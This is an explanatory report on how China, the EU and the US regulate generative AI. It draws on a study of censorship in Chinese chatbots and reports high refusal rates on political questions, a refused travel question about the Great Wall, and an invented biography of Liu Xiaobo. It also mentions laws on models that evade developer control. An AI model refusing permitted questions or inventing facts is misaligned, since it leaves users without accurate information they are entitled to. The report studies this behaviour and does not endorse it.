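Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four were Chinese: BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The other five were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The developers of all four Chinese models helped draft at least one of the two technical documents.

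Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, shortly before the final interim measures came out. They based them on events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. They then counted refusals, measured the length of the answers and looked for completely inaccurate answers, meaning those that left out the key facts.

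When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

The Chinese and American models differed less clearly in accuracy. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was around 8%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

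Besides regulation, training data might lead a Chinese model to avoid a subject. Chinese developers train their models partly on a web that has been censored for decades, so a model might avoid a subject because its training data contains little about it. To test this, Pan and Xu also asked the same questions in English. If the training data explained everything, the models should have refused far more often in Chinese. Both the Chinese and American models refused somewhat more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

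Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss or look up on Baidu. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap between them and the American models shrank. This is good evidence that Chinese models are not simply weaker or more cautious in general. It is less useful for telling whether regulation or training data explains the refusals, because a censored web would also lack material on the sensitive subjects and have plenty on the others.

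The kind of failure may be a better clue, because refusals are stronger evidence of deliberate censorship than errors are. A model that knows little about Liu Xiaobo might well invent a Japanese scientist, whereas a stock apology looks more like something a developer added on purpose.

The timing also fits regulation as a cause, but only loosely. ChatGLM refused least of the four and was the only Chinese model whose version dated from before the interim measures took effect, though Pan and Xu warn that its academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate. Chinese chatbots were already refusing questions about Xi in March 2023, so the interim measures cannot be the whole cause. Pan and Xu conclude that the other explanations cannot account for the whole difference, but they do not claim to have shown that regulation causes the refusals.

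Other research shows that training data can change a model's answers about China without a regulator's involvement. In an experiment described by Fortune (2026), researchers further trained a model on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text. The model had previously called China an autocracy, but after this training it described the country as democratic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which no Chinese regulator had approved, was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 68.8% of the time. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who co-authored research on how governments influence chatbots through the web, told UC San Diego that this was not evidence of companies trying to please those governments.

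In China the two causes are hard to separate even in principle, because the technical standard requires companies to filter their training data. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, which gives examples of both. Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources", and companies including the security firm 360 improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic content.

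The study probably understates the censorship ordinary users encounter. Pan and Xu questioned the models through APIs rather than consumer apps, and measured only individual answers. In manual tests, they also saw whole conversations shut down and deleted. Even nonpolitical questions could be refused. DeepSeek wouldn't give them travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription on the rocks nearby praises Mao Zedong.

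## How do China's rules compare with those of the European Union and the United States?

China's rules on generative AI mainly govern the content it produces for the public. The European Union's AI Act regulates risky uses of AI and, separately, the large models behind many products. The United States has no federal law on advanced AI. Some states have their own laws, which deal with catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Of the three, only China routinely makes companies wait for a regulator's acceptance before they open a chatbot to the public, although American officials have begun to hold back individual models without a licensing law.

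| | China | European Union | United States (state laws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | A generative AI service for the mainland public, with extra checks if it can shape opinion | A risky use, such as screening job applicants, or a general-purpose model | A very powerful model, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Approval before release | Yes in practice, through model registration | Not for general-purpose models; makers of high-risk systems must assess them first, usually by themselves | No |
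| Harms named | Subversion, separatism, damage to the nation's image, discrimination, obscenity, harmful falsehoods | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights; large-scale risks from the most powerful models | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model |
| Who is liable for output | The provider, as producer of the content | No general rule on output; makers of defective software may owe compensation | No special rule; ordinary law applies |

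### Europe: risky uses and powerful models

On its page *AI Act*, the European Commission calls the law "the first-ever legal framework on AI". China's rules on recommendation algorithms were more than two years old when the Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Act covers far more kinds of AI.

The EU's AI Act sorts uses by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, software that reads emotions at work or school. High-risk uses include hiring, exams, credit scoring, policing and border control. Makers of high-risk systems must check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and assess the system before selling it. The act sets transparency requirements for chatbots and deepfake tools, and no requirements of any kind for most other software.

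The closest EU equivalent of China's public-opinion trigger is the entry on the high-risk list for systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. A general chatbot is not covered merely because millions of people discuss politics with it.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a package of changes known as the Digital Omnibus, and the deadline for most systems on the high-risk list moved to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the package as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, criticizes the package for leaving those provisions in place. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen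 Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time.

The Act's other main part covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation, explain their models to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. China's rules go further on data by requiring companies to sample their training data and discard bad sources.

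The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, protect it from theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer does not need permission to release the model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes or have the model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The CAC's 2023 draft set a maximum fine of 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000, which the CAC later dropped. The CAC has less need for fines because it can keep a chatbot offline.

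China's and the EU's rules are most alike on labelling. Daws (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* that Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a machine, and makers of generative AI systems must mark output in a form that software can detect. Organizations must disclose any deepfakes they publish. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

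Generators already on the market in August had until 2 December to add the marks. Two new bans took effect the same day, according to BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*. The Omnibus had added restrictions on non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains.

China's labelling rules apply to more people than the EU's. Anyone in China who posts AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms must check uploads for labels. The EU's AI Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes and has no equivalent requirement for platforms to check.

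### The United States: catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve, for example, help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

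*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea as letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but does not need approval.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026 and said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

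Congress has legislated on one kind of deepfake. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images on request. Congress has passed no law on advanced models. Eleven AI bills left committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

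For much of the year the bills also threatened the state laws. A House draft would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September proposed overriding them and letting Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

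*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills now before Congress. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

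The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, comes closest to Chinese practice because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Zhang, called China the first and only country to require a license for generative AI services. The act's licensing system would target dangerous models, whereas the Chinese process depends above all on how a chatbot answers. The act would also rely on independent organizations for testing.

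Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would "in effect" formalize what the Trump administration already does. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess it. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that officials had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities.

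This resembles the early history of China's model registration, when officials held products back first and lawyers worked out the procedure afterwards. The criteria are also hard to see in both countries, although members of Congress could ask about the American ones in public. The CAC doesn't publish its test questions. In June, a group in Congress asked what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" lay behind a federal export-control decision on frontier AI, according to the office of Rep. Liccardo.

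Other federal measures are voluntary. In September six companies signed a safety accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

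### Who is liable for what a model writes?

The interim measures treat a Chinese provider as the producer of whatever its model generates, but the provider owes the resulting duties mainly to the state.

The AI Act punishes companies for neglecting their duties, and a single bad answer is not in itself a violation. People who suffer harm will have a clearer claim under a revised product liability directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so the maker of a defective AI system may have to pay for injuries, damaged property or destroyed data, but it does not cover harm to reputation.

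California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to report an incident or to follow its own published plan. Someone harmed by a chatbot must rely on ordinary law, such as negligence. The SAFE AI Act would change this by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

### What the rules leave out

China's exemption for research and in-house use lets a company train a very powerful model and use it internally without registration. Even for public services, the document behind the security assessment included no test for dangers such as help with biological weapons. California's law focuses on such risks and also covers internal use, requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. The SAFE AI Act would require the government to test models before companies use them internally.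 The EU's AI Act exempts scientific research and most testing before a product reaches the market.

The rules also differ on open weights, model files that anyone can download and run. The interim measures do not mention open weights. They regulate services, so they apply most clearly to a company that runs the model for the public in mainland China, which has to register it. Publishing the files alone appears to fall outside the measures, and the CAC cannot in practice enforce them against people who run the files abroad.

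The model files can still contain some of the censorship. A service's filter is not part of the files, but refusals that a developer has trained into a model remain in every copy unless someone retrains it. Sheehan expected similar effects in 2023, when he wrote that China's rules could influence content controls on language models in Indonesia.

The AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. California's law has no such exemption, because it counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as releasing it.

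The American catastrophic-risk laws do not cover smaller developers or more ordinary harms, such as a cloned voice in a fake advertisement, which China's deep synthesis provisions address. But neither set of Chinese rules limits state surveillance. The AI Act restricts police use of facial recognition, while the Chinese government, as Zhang notes, is a major customer for it.

### Model, brake or accelerator?

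Scholars disagree about what other countries should learn from China's approach. Sheehan thinks they can learn from its structure without sharing its aims. China has regulated one technology at a time, and each set of rules gave officials experience and tools they could reuse in the next. He criticizes Western commentators who dismiss the rules as meaningless because the Communist Party can ignore them, and American politicians who use them mainly as a reason to hurry.

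Sheehan accepts that controlling information is a central goal of all three sets of Chinese rules, but he argues that the same tools could serve democratic oversight. He also points to provisions that have little to do with censorship. The rules on recommendation algorithms protect workers whose schedules are set by software, forbid excessive price discrimination and let users turn recommendations off.

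His argument works well for disclosure and labels, which Europe now requires too, but less well for model registration. Registration is powerful in large part because officials can judge a chatbot's answers as they see fit. American courts would almost certainly reject a license that depended on a chatbot's political opinions, so Congress could adopt the procedure only if it tested for something else.

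China's speed would also be hard to copy. The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhang observes that Western regulators often face long legislative processes and judicial oversight. Still, a single comprehensive law can fail to anticipate what will need regulating. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them later.

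Abiri and Huang see the interim measures as a deliberate slowdown. They note that the party's leaders stressed risk prevention in 2023, which Xi Jinping had not done in 2018 when he called for research into AI's legal and ethical implications. They argue that China's caution could ease a "race to the bottom", in which countries neglect safety for fear of falling behind, and give the rest of the world time to think about regulation.

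Abiri and Huang attribute the slowdown mainly to domestic politics, so information control is consistent with their explanation, but it is a problem for their hopes. A government that slows chatbots because it fears their output has little reason to slow research in a closed laboratory, and the final measures exempt such research. Politically motivated caution can also end abruptly. Abiri and Huang themselves mention China's zero-Covid policy, which ended quickly once the political principle behind it changed.

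Later events cast doubt on the idea that China was deliberately slowing the industry. The CAC has registered more than a thousand generative AI services, though nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules. Beijing officials also advertise faster approvals, which a government trying to hold the industry back would be unlikely to do.

Zhang reads the same measures as a signal that the state wants AI to grow. In her account, they offer the public little protection and help mobilize ministries, companies and local governments behind the industry. The state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, which makes it reluctant to regulate them strictly. China's weak economy and American limits on chip exports made it more reluctant. Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, at the risk of accidents that regulators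 are not ready for.

Zhang also writes that fear of losing control over public discourse was the main reason China regulated AI so early. This is consistent with her emphasis on leniency if the state is strict about political speech and relaxed about harms that do not yet threaten stability. The security assessment largely supports this reading, since it includes detailed tests of political answers and none for biological weapons. Her account explains the rules better than a general policy of caution does. However, her phrase "little" protection now seems too harsh, because the labelling measures came after her paper and the CAC's 2026 campaigns against impersonation and fake disaster footage protect ordinary people as well as the party.

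### Plans for more legislation

In 2023 Sheehan expected China's separate rules to lead to a national AI law on the scale of the EU's. China still had no such law in November 2026, when its economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*). If those standards cover development, they could apply to models that companies train and use internally, which the interim measures don't cover. The agency also promotes the AI industry and co-signed the softened measures in 2023.
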